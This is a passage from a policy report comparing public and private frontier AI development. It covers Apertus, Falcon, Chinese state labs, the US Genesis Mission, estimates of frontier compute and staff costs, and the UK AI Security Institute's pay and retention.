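The Apertus team compared its model mainly with other open models. Apertus averaged 67.5% on a group of general language tests, against 67.3% for a Meta Llama model of the same size and 69.8% for a similar Alibaba model, both released in 2024. It did worse in mathematics and programming. Private labs already had more advanced models. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month before Apertus, solved about three quarters of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Apertus lacked the extended training in step-by-step reasoning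 that such results depend on.

The Swiss team was also pursuing goals that can lower a model's scores. It left out text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even text collected before they opted out. About 40% of its training data was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh. It published its methods and training data in enough detail for others to check them. A Swiss ministry might value these features more than slightly higher mathematics scores.

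Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, came closer to the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute, which the Abu Dhabi government funds, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, and it briefly led a popular ranking of open models. It scored about 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored 86% six months earlier. The institute used about seven million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The technical paper on Falcon has 14 authors, while OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023, though not all worked on models.

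Falcon wasn't wholly in-house either. The institute trained it on Amazon's cloud, and some of the team came from LightOn, a French AI company. The institute later turned to smaller models, and its Falcon 3 series, released in December 2024, went up to 10 billion parameters. This meant Abu Dhabi was no longer trying to match the largest private models, though small models are cheap to run and may suit many users better. K2 Think, a 2025 reasoning model from a public university in Abu Dhabi and the technology group G42, was built on an Alibaba model.

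### China's state laboratories and private developers

China is a useful comparison because its public laboratories and private companies work under the same government and face much the same American restrictions on chips. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the national and city governments support, was an early developer of very large models. In June 2021 it announced WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. WuDao used only some of its parameters for each piece of text, so this comparison makes it look better than it was. It never became a widely used product.

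The academy may have mattered more because of the people who worked there. Tang Jie, who led the WuDao work, is a founder of the AI company Zhipu. Yang Zhilin, who contributed to WuDao, founded Moonshot in 2023. The academy became better known for tools that other developers use, including open software for searching text by meaning.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed body, has continued to release capable models under the name Intern. It also runs OpenCompass, a widely used set of tests for comparing models. The laboratory built Intern-S1, a scientific model released in July 2025, by adding its own image-processing component to a language model from Alibaba's Qwen family and training the combination further on scientific material. By then private companies were leading model development. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, had released a reasoning model in January 2025 that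 came close to OpenAI's best public one in mathematics and programming. Moonshot released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July, and public laboratories in two countries built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

An essay in the Cairo Review describes how Beijing steers the companies through procurement, allocations of computing power, partnerships with state-owned firms and rules on registering models. Their success is therefore not purely the result of private enterprise, and Beijing has little need to own them. The essay also argues that a nationalised laboratory might lose its best researchers and slow down, even with privileged access to state computers. The record so far is consistent with that argument, but no leading Chinese laboratory has been nationalised, so it remains untested.

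Budgets are hard to compare because public laboratories can receive computing time as well as money, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have published little about their total spending. The laboratories also have different duties. A company that sells access to a model has a strong reason to make it the best on the market, while a public laboratory may satisfy its sponsors with research papers, shared tools and trained students.

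### What the Genesis Mission has built

The most ambitious American public AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The executive order gave the department 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of a shared AI platform, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*.

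The department showed the platform in July 2026, about a month before that deadline, though the demonstration was pre-recorded. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a single sign-on for all partners, national-laboratory data sets, simulation tools and a "Model Access Gateway" through which scientists can use frontier models without buying access themselves. Staff at Oak Ridge worked on the sign-on, and several other laboratories built components. Connecting dozens of institutions with different security rules is difficult, so this is substantial in-house work, but it improves the government's ability to use frontier models and does not produce one.

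The department has also spread money across many scientific projects. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI in science, largely at national laboratories, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). In July 2026 it chose another 278 projects and allocated them $250 million, an average of about $900,000 each. Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories 87, according to *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

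Twelve larger awards followed in October, worth $159 million in total. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists projects on enzyme design, geothermal energy and automating particle accelerators. One award goes to a private company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, to build a digital replica of its fusion device. Some teams will train specialised models, but none of the listed projects would produce a rival to Claude or ChatGPT.

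EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reports that the programme's director, Darío Gil, said the laboratories will adapt existing models with their own data and specialist knowledge rather than build leading models independently. He expects laboratory staff to use open models for about 75% of the text they process with AI, to keep costs down. Lockwood would presumably approve, since he thinks the government has missed its chance to lead in AI generally but has a particular interest in science, safety and security.

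Private partners supply much of what the programme uses. In October 2026, 11 technology companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia accounted for $1 billion, AMD for $500 million and OpenAI for $200 million. By December, Nvidia put the total at $2.5 billion from 70 partners. These totals probably include some or all of the more than $800 million that the Department of Energy announced in July, so adding the figures together would risk double-counting.

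For comparison, the White House science adviser said in July that federal commitments to the programme exceeded $5 billion (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). On those numbers, partners supply about a third of the combined total. This estimate is rough, because a company can value its credits at list prices that few large customers pay, and Nvidia will deliver its contribution over five years. The programme also depends on the companies more than their share of the budget suggests, because they provide the chips and the most capable general models. Nvidia says it is involved in more than 170 of the first-phase projects and all 14 of the second-phase ones.

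The Department of Energy's new supercomputers also combine public and private resources. Amir (2026) reported in November, in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, that Lux, which AMD supplied to Oak Ridge, had become the first Genesis supercomputer to go live. When the department announced Lux, it said that it would host the machine, the companies would provide the hardware and capital, and the department and the companies would share the computing power. That gives the state less control than it has over an ordinary laboratory supercomputer. A larger system called Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory with Nvidia and Oracle, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025).

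The programme's future is uncertain. Gil told Axios that it needs more research money from Congress and a bipartisan law to last (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). He also disputes reports that his office was diverting money from other research to pay for the programme (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

### Public ownership or small budgets?

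Apertus and Falcon had far less money than the private frontier, so any weakness in their models may be due more to budget than to government ownership. Comparing training runs helps a little to separate the two. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation in a run as six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens.

| Model | Ownership | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated computation (10²⁴ operations) |
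| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 180B, 2023 | State-funded institute | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Private company | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | Private company | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | Public institutions | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 |

The comparison with Llama supports the budget explanation, because Meta used about six times as much computation as the Swiss team and did so a year earlier. But DeepSeek used about half as much computation as the Swiss and produced a much stronger model, particularly in mathematics and programming, so the size of the final training run can't explain the whole gap.

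Money could still explain much of DeepSeek's success. Its figure of under $6 million covers the training of V3 but leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek's parent hedge fund had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before DeepSeek existed. Those chips gave its researchers room to find an efficient design, which made the final run cheap. A government that budgeted only for the final run would probably not get the same result.

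Goals also matter. The Swiss wanted a model that outsiders could inspect, and they accepted limits on their data that DeepSeek didn't impose on itself. Public ownership made those goals more likely, but a government could tell a public laboratory to pursue performance instead. Pay and hiring rules may be harder to change than goals.

China offers somewhat better evidence that organisation matters, because Shanghai AI Laboratory chose to build on a private company's model even though it had state backing. Similarly, the director of Genesis preferred to adapt models built by others, even though its sponsors had announced billions of dollars. Neither case shows that a public laboratory would fail if it tried to lead, since reusing a good open model is a sensible way to save money whoever owns the laboratory.

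No project so far has been a public laboratory with a frontier-sized budget, full-time staff and orders to compete. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had the money and the orders, but contractors did most of the work, and neither faced private rivals selling a similar product. Nighohossian's prediction that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished has therefore not been tested at full scale. Sitaraman and Pascal can reasonably cite Apertus as proof that public institutions can train a competent model, though it was far behind the best private models when it was released.

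## What does frontier AI cost, and what would public money buy?

No government has paid for a frontier laboratory, so the best guide to the price is what private developers spend. They used to keep most of that secret. In autumn 2026 Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public, and these are the most detailed figures available for a frontier company.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

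Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on infrastructure and computing power between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That was 58% of its $17.0 billion revenue and almost six times the $1.7 billion it spent on staff. Sacra, an investment-research site, puts spending on computing power and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. The accounts for these months are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

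In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. It expects to replace this with cheaper capacity. It made an operating loss of $567 million on expenses of $17.5 billion, and a net loss of $23.3 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) traces most of the net loss to an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes most of it to computing costs, but that can't be right, because those costs are included in the much smaller operating loss.

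OpenAI is probably spending more. It has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit.

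OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies. A government could do the same and start without first building data centres. Epoch AI usually assumes a rent of $1.50 to $3 per H100 per hour. At $2, OpenAI's average fleet during 2025 would have cost about $19 billion. That is close to the roughly $17 billion implied by its budget, which suggests that $2 is a reasonable price for the calculations below.

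Part of these bills pays for serving customers, which a government that wanted only to develop a model could avoid. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving in 2025. If those splits have roughly held, each company now spends about $25 billion a year on research compute (experiments and training), based on two thirds of Anthropic's current yearly rate of nearly $40 billion and half of OpenAI's $50 billion. That is a fair estimate of the research compute cost of staying at the frontier in late 2026.

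### Why the final training run understates the bill

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at $5 billion, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs that produced its released models. Public debate often counts only the final run as the cost of a model, which would have left out about nine tenths of this spending.

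OpenAI spent the rest on experiments at various scales, basic research, and synthetic training data generated by existing models. Developers also train some models they never release.

The largest of those final runs was probably GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for it, over 90 to 165 days. At $2 per H100-hour, the midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $430 million. If everything worked the first time, a legislature that voted that amount to build a similar model would cover only the last few months of a much longer project.

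The $5 billion is partly an estimate. Epoch AI took it from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The total also includes $2 billion of research compute, a figure that depends on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI was spreading that cost over two years. A different guess would change the 10% somewhat, but final runs would still be a small part of the total.

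Two smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared these with estimates of what the companies' final training runs cost.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
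| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of money spent, not of computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail and researchers look for bugs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the useful computation than of the money. A government would also have to pay for the idle time.

### Why a follower can spend less

A laboratory willing to follow the leaders can skip many of their experiments. It can read what they publish and pick up rumours about the rest. It can also study how a rival's model behaves to infer how the rival built it, or train its own model on the rival model's answers, which is called distillation. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible can save the laboratory a year of work on alternatives.

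If this is how followers save money, final runs should make up a larger share of their research compute. The share is 23% at MiniMax and 10% at OpenAI, but Z.ai hardly differs from OpenAI. MiniMax's figure also depends on a rough estimate for its Hailuo video models, without which it drops to about 12%. As Denain and Wu point out, three companies are too few to settle the question.

The totals are more persuasive than the shares. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. Some of the extra spending gave OpenAI better models and a wider range of them. But the Chinese companies made useful models too, and could hardly have done so for a few hundred million dollars if they had also had to discover everything OpenAI discovered.

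A public laboratory might not be able to follow as cheaply. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. An agency that did the same would probably break its supplier's terms of use, and it would need that supplier's goodwill for other things. It could ask the supplier for permission and pay for it. It could also legally start from an open-weight model, but then it would be adapting a model rather than training its own.

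Following behind the frontier is also getting more expensive. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent $183 million in the first half of 2025 alone. The two figures may not cover exactly the same costs, but Z.ai's spending seems to have risen several times over within a year.

### A price ladder for public capacity

The estimates below are for one year. The cost of testing comes from an existing public body, and the other three are calculated from what private companies pay.

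| What the government wants | Basis of the estimate | Cost per year | Multiple of AISI's budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To test other people's models | AISI's budget | $88 million | 1 |
| To adapt an open-weight model and run it for officials | 100 staff and 3,000 rented chips | About $80 million | About 1 |
| To train its own model, some months behind the frontier | Total spending of MiniMax and Z.ai | $420 million to $620 million in 2025; perhaps $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion in 2026 | 5 to 7; perhaps 14 to 21 |
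| To match the frontier | Research compute and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI | About $30 billion | About 340 |

**Testing.** AISI's budget leaves out the value of its access to national supercomputers, so another country copying AISI without such machines would pay more.

**Adapting an open-weight model.** This estimate assumes 1,000 H100s for fine-tuning and experiments, and 2,000 to run the finished model. A thousand chips running for a year at a quarter of their maximum speed would do about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the Swiss institutes used to train Apertus from scratch, so 1,000 is a generous number for fine-tuning. OpenAI served about a billion users in 2025 with roughly 870,000 chips, or one chip for every 1,150 people. At that ratio, 2,000 chips would serve 2.3 million people. Officials who set a model to work on long tasks would use much more computing power than the average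 ChatGPT user, so a few hundred thousand users is a safer guess.

Renting the 3,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $53 million a year, and 100 staff at an assumed $300,000 each, including overheads, would add $30 million. Across Epoch AI's range of rental prices, the total would be about $70 million to $110 million a year. This is close to AISI's budget by coincidence, and a government could start with a tenth of the amount.

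MiniMax and Z.ai train models some months behind the frontier. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai spent $312 million in the first six, or about $420 million and $620 million a year. These totals include marketing, serving customers and other things a ministry might not need. Research compute and staff alone would cost about $250 million a year at MiniMax and $510 million at Z.ai, though a Western government would probably pay more for staff.

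The higher range for 2026 assumes that, to stay the same distance behind, a follower has to triple its spending, as OpenAI is doing. That may be too pessimistic, since a follower can use the leaders' newer methods as they leak out. A government could also spend far less and accept a model further behind, as Switzerland did.

**Matching the frontier.** The estimate adds about $5 billion for staff and other costs to the $25 billion for research compute. Anthropic's staff costs are nearly $7 billion a year, but that includes sales staff, and about two thirds of it is paid in shares, which a ministry can't offer. The estimate excludes the cost of running the model for users.

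The $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission would pay for about two months of the frontier bill at its current level. Private developers can raise such sums from investors. Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before expenses, enough to cover the bill for about two years.

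The gap between the last two rows of the table matters most for policy. A rich country can afford to train its own model if it accepts being behind the frontier. Reaching the frontier would cost perhaps 15 to 25 times as much, and the extra money would mostly pay for experiments that private companies are already running.

### What an AISI ten times larger could do

AISI's present annual budget would cover less than one day of Anthropic's spending on compute. Multiplying that budget by ten, to about $880 million a year, would cover just over eight days.

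For testing, though, $880 million is a lot of money. If AISI's technical staff grew in proportion to its budget, it would have more than 1,000 of them. They could test every important model before and after release and keep testing as developers changed the safeguards, whereas a small team can test only a few models and can't keep returning to them. They could also examine the internals of large open-weight models to study how dangerous behaviour arises, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

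If an AISI with ten times the budget spent half of it on chips, the $440 million would rent about 25,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour. That's between one and two percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A year's use would come to roughly 9 million chip-days, within the range of 3.6 million to 16.5 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for the final training run of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. AISI could perhaps repeat that run if someone supplied the know-how and it used the chips for nothing else that year.

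A better use would be a mid-sized training programme. $880 million is more than MiniMax or Z.ai spent in 2025, so such a body could train a competent model. Its staff would then understand training first-hand, unlike testers who only see finished models, and could deliberately train flawed models to check whether their tests caught the flaws. Training at full scale would take most of the money away from testing, and the budget might already be too small at 2026 prices.

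It could not discover the dangers of next-generation models by building them before developers do, so it would still depend on developers for early access to their best models.

A tenfold AISI would not outspend the developers on safety research either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for one week, 13 to 20 July. If that week was typical and the 6% applies to the whole $25 billion, both of which are big assumptions, Anthropic is using about $1.5 billion of compute a year on safety work. That is well above the enlarged institute's total budget, and even half as much would nearly match it. The institute's advantage would be that it could study what the companies preferred not to, and publish the results.

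### Why buying is cheap per use

Developing a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a billion. Each extra user adds only the cost of the chips used to answer their questions. If development costs *F* a year, *n* people use the model, and serving each of them costs *c* a year, the average annual cost per person is *F*/*n* + *c*.

If *F* is $25 billion, a government that developed a frontier model only for five million civil servants and soldiers would pay $5,000 a year for each of them, before the cost of serving any requests. Spread over a billion users, the same $25 billion comes to $25 each.

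Heavy users cover much more of the cost than other commercial customers. At the end of September 2026, according to Rijo, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 of them had passed $10 million. An agency that spent $10 million a year would be among the company's larger customers, but it would supply only about 0.015% of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and so cover less than $4 million of the $25 billion research bill. The full $200 million that the Pentagon may pay each of four developers would cover about three days of research compute at one of them.

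A government that licenses AI also avoids the risk of paying for capacity it does not need. Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and Rubio-Licht reports that about $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030. Most of its revenue, however, depends on how much customers use each month, and many could leave without breaking a contract. If demand is lower than expected, a ministry with an ordinary licence can use less, while Anthropic still has to pay for its data centres. A government that had built its own data centres would also have to keep paying for them, and would have to justify the unused capacity to its auditors.

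Some of that risk could return to the taxpayer, because ministers might feel obliged to rescue a developer that failed after the government had come to rely on it. Under Schneier and Sanders's proposal to nationalise failing AI companies, the state would at least get the company in return for its money, but it would then have to pay to keep the models current.

### What dependence costs

So far, competition has kept prices falling, even for customers who did nothing to get a lower price. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

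This may not last. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for what it has ordered. The company could reach that by selling more, but if growth keeps slowing, it will be tempted to charge more to the customers who find it hardest to leave. Government agencies are likely to be among them, because security approvals, classified data and slow procurement make switching harder.

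Suppose an agency pays a developer $50 million a year, and switching to a rival would cost $40 million in new software, retraining and approvals. Over a five-year contract, the developer could raise its price by almost $8 million a year, or 16%, before switching became cheaper. That increase would be unwelcome but affordable, and it is far less than the cost of building a public frontier laboratory, so higher prices alone can't justify one.

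The case is stronger if the worry is that a supplier will withdraw. A government could keep an adapted open-weight model ready as a fallback for about $80 million a year, on the estimate above. That would make no sense for a single agency with a $50 million AI bill, but it would add 8% to the costs of a whole government that spent $1 billion a year on AI services. The fallback would be some months behind the supplier's best model, and officials would have to use it regularly to be sure it worked.

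This kind of insurance doesn't cover jobs that need the best model. For those jobs, the government has to hope that its suppliers don't all refuse at the same time, or pay one of them enough to make refusal unlikely.

### A model with only one customer

The government loses the low price per use when it asks for a model nobody else would buy. An intelligence agency might want one trained on intercepted messages, or a weapons laboratory might want one containing information that no developer would sell to the public. The price then depends on how much of the work the developer can reuse.

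- Fine-tuning an existing commercial model for one agency might take 1,000 chips and 50 staff for a year, or about $33 million on the same assumptions as before. Other customers have already paid for the model underneath.
- Training a separate model from the beginning, with methods that the developer already knows, would mean paying for a final run. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, all the final runs in a $25 billion research programme would cost about $2.5 billion, and one of them less.
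- If the research itself had no commercial use, the government would have to pay for the experiments too. To stay at the frontier in such a field it could end up paying something like the full $25 billion a year, without owning the laboratory unless it had negotiated that.

A developer would also want compensation for what its chips could have earned elsewhere. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $1.72 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. That average includes research compute, so it doesn't show what another dollar spent on compute would earn, but a company renting extra chips at short notice clearly has other uses for its chips. A government wanting a custom model at such a time would probably have to pay well above cost.

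In-house capacity has its smallest cost disadvantage on secret projects, because a contractor can't share those costs with commercial customers either. The contractor still has the know-how from its commercial work, which is worth billions as long as the secret model resembles the commercial one. A public laboratory may be just as cheap for a small specialised model unlike the contractor's commercial ones, such as a model that controls a particular scientific instrument.

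### Waiting is cheap and keeping up is not

An ability that only the best models have this year tends to get cheaper. Anthropic, for example, has cut prices on new versions of its models. Schneier and Sanders estimate that open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier. If they are right, an agency that waits a year could probably download a model about as good as today's best and pay only for the staff and chips to run it.

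A benchmark can overstate a cheap model's ability if the developer trained the model on similar questions, so an agency should test the cheap model on its own files before it cancels the expensive one. The total bill may still rise after the switch, because officials usually find more uses for a cheaper model.

Even with those reservations, a tax office that wants help with routine letters has little reason to use frontier AI. It can wait a year, then buy the same ability for less or download a model that has it.

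Staying at the frontier means paying for the improvements that make last year's models cheap. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in 2023. If a government matched the frontier in 2026 with $25 billion of research compute and the leaders then tripled their spending each year, it would need $75 billion in 2027 to keep up. If its budget stayed flat, it would be spending a third as much as the leaders after one year and a ninth as much after two.

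Government-built computers go out of date in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a computer ordered to match the record and built in 21 months would open with an eighth of the record capacity. It would be just as useful for testing and for adapting open models, but a parliament that had funded it as a frontier machine would need to vote for more funding almost at once to stay at the frontier.

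None of these growth rates can continue for many years, because the money and the electricity would run out. A slowdown would help a public laboratory, which could then catch up without tripling its budget every year. It would also help the private companies, because each model would earn money for longer before they had to replace it.

Some government work can't wait for prices to fall. An agency that defends power stations against hackers needs to know what the newest model can do by the time hackers get it, and it can't learn that from a cheap model that is a year old. If the developer is willing, the agency can get the newest model quickly, perhaps before release, for the price of a licence or a testing agreement. Building a frontier model to guarantee the same access would cost about $30 billion in the first year.

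## Can a government recruit and keep the people?

Staff account for at most a sixth of the $30 billion a year that a government would need to match the frontier. Most of the rest would go on computing power, which anyone with enough money can rent. People are harder to get because they can refuse the job or quit.

### Pay for a senior research engineer

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a special pay scale for technical staff, with five levels from £65,000 to £145,000. Its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed in September 2026, lists each salary as base pay plus a "technical allowance". AISI also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of base pay, excluding the allowance.

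The advertisement doesn't match job titles to levels, so suppose a senior research engineer joins at the top of level 5, on £115,000. The pension contribution is calculated only on the £61,620 of base pay and comes to £17,851. The total package is therefore £132,851, or about $177,000 at $1.33 to the pound. This may be generous, because the AI Security Institute expected to hire for another research team at level 4, and at level 5 only for exceptional candidates, according to its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement of June 2026.

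In the United States, the pay scale that covers most federal staff had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. Agencies could add bonuses, but salary and bonuses together could not exceed $250,600. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes two ways around the limit. The Office of Personnel Management can approve "critical position pay" for particular jobs, and the Pentagon can pay a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the normal scales.

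The brief cites median pay of over $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies, based on what employees report to Levels.fyi. Senior engineers at the leading developers can expect more. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in San Francisco at roughly $300,000 to $500,000, plus shares. Shares make up about two thirds of Anthropic's staff costs. If the same proportion applied to an engineer with a $400,000 salary, the package would be worth $1.2 million a year.

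| Job | Salary | Additions | Yearly total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, top of level 5 | $153,000 | $24,000 pension contribution | $177,000 |
| AISI, level 7 | $193,000 | $29,000 pension contribution | $222,000 |
| US agency, 2025 limits | Up to $195,200 | Bonuses, up to the overall limit | Up to $250,600, before pension |
| AI company, median software engineer | Not separated | Includes shares | Over $500,000 |
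| Anthropic, illustrative senior engineer | $400,000 | $800,000 in shares | $1.2 million |

An engineer who spent three years at AISI on level 5 would give up almost $1 million compared with the median, or about $3 million compared with the Anthropic example. The second figure is consistent with a New York Times report that many AISI staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages.

Longer hours at private labs narrow the pay gap a little. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during big development pushes, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). If the median engineer averages 60 hours a week and the AISI engineer 40, the private job pays 1.9 times as much per hour, compared with 2.8 times per year.

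Shares can also end up worth far more or less than when the employee received them. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a prospective $900 billion in May 2026, which made many early employees rich even though new share issues had diluted their stakes. A rise of that proportion can't happen again from $900 billion, so a recruit who chooses AISI over Anthropic today gives up a smaller potential gain than one who did so in 2023. Early employees who have sold their shares may also find a government salary easier to accept.

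### How AISI hired more than 100 technical staff

By June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. Pay helped, even though it was far below private-sector levels. The Stack noted that AISI's first advertisements, in 2023, offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. AISI's technical staff can earn more than its head. Its *Director AISI* advertisement offered £100,000 to £162,500 to run the organisation jointly with the chief research officer.

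The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, also helped AISI recruit. British departments normally have to fill jobs through fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. In 2024 the Commission began giving AISI "class approvals", which let it hire a small number of people for a given type of role without a separate exception for each. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report back to the Commission. The Commission then raised the number of exceptions and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

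The AI Security Institute (AISI) probably didn't get its hiring time down to a week, and the Commission doesn't claim that it did. According to AISI's *Careers* page, technical candidates face one or two skills tests and two to four interviews before any vetting.

The work itself attracted people too. Geoffrey Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination is important and under-resourced, and urged other technical people to join. AISI offers staff a direct line to the prime minister's office, access to unreleased models, and the chance to publish without pressure to ship a product. One of its teams can study the step-by-step reasoning of models from several companies, which an academic would find hard to arrange.

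Some of these attractions depend on companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The report reached the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If companies did that often, AISI would lose a recruiting advantage as well as its evidence. Freedom to publish is also limited, since AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

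AISI's pay advantage is shrinking. In April 2024 it advertised £105,000 to £135,000 for levels 5 and 6, the same range it offered in September 2026. Level 7 pays £145,000, the same as in an April 2025 advertisement copied on the jobs site Jobijoba. Base pay at that level has since risen by £5,835, but AISI cut the allowance by the same amount, so the employee gained only about £1,700 a year in pension contributions while prices rose.

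Managers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) know that this is a problem. In mid-2026 they advertised a £44,620 job working on pay and retention, which the *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* notice describes as top priorities for the director and the chief technical officer.

### Departures and length of stay

AISI doesn't appear to publish its staff turnover or how long people stay, so outsiders can't properly judge whether it keeps its staff. Some turnover was planned. The April 2024 job was temporary, lasting 12 to 24 months, and some staff described their time to The New York Times as a "tour of duty". Even the director has to agree only to a non-binding expectation of staying three years.

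How long staff stay greatly affects how many people a government has to recruit. If 100 technical staff stay for two years on average, AISI has to replace 50 a year to stay the same size. If they stay for four years, it has to replace 25. Short stays are less of a problem for testing a chatbot, which takes weeks, than for building a system to train large models, where a newcomer may need months to learn how the system works.

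Changes in AISI's leadership are public. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-creator of AISI, left in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). The *Careers* page now describes both Irving and Yarin Gal, once AISI's research director, as former leaders. AISI has had three directors since 2023. The first, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within the same department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Adam Beaumont then came from the intelligence agency GCHQ as interim director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up AISI, was appointed to succeed Beaumont.

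Some of these moves aren't losses, because a promotion to the parent department keeps the person's knowledge inside government. Jade Leung, previously chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

Some staff leave for reasons that higher pay probably wouldn't fix. Several AISI employees have taken leave or resigned because of the psychological strain of studying AI's dangers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*.

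### Lockwood's argument that money is not enough

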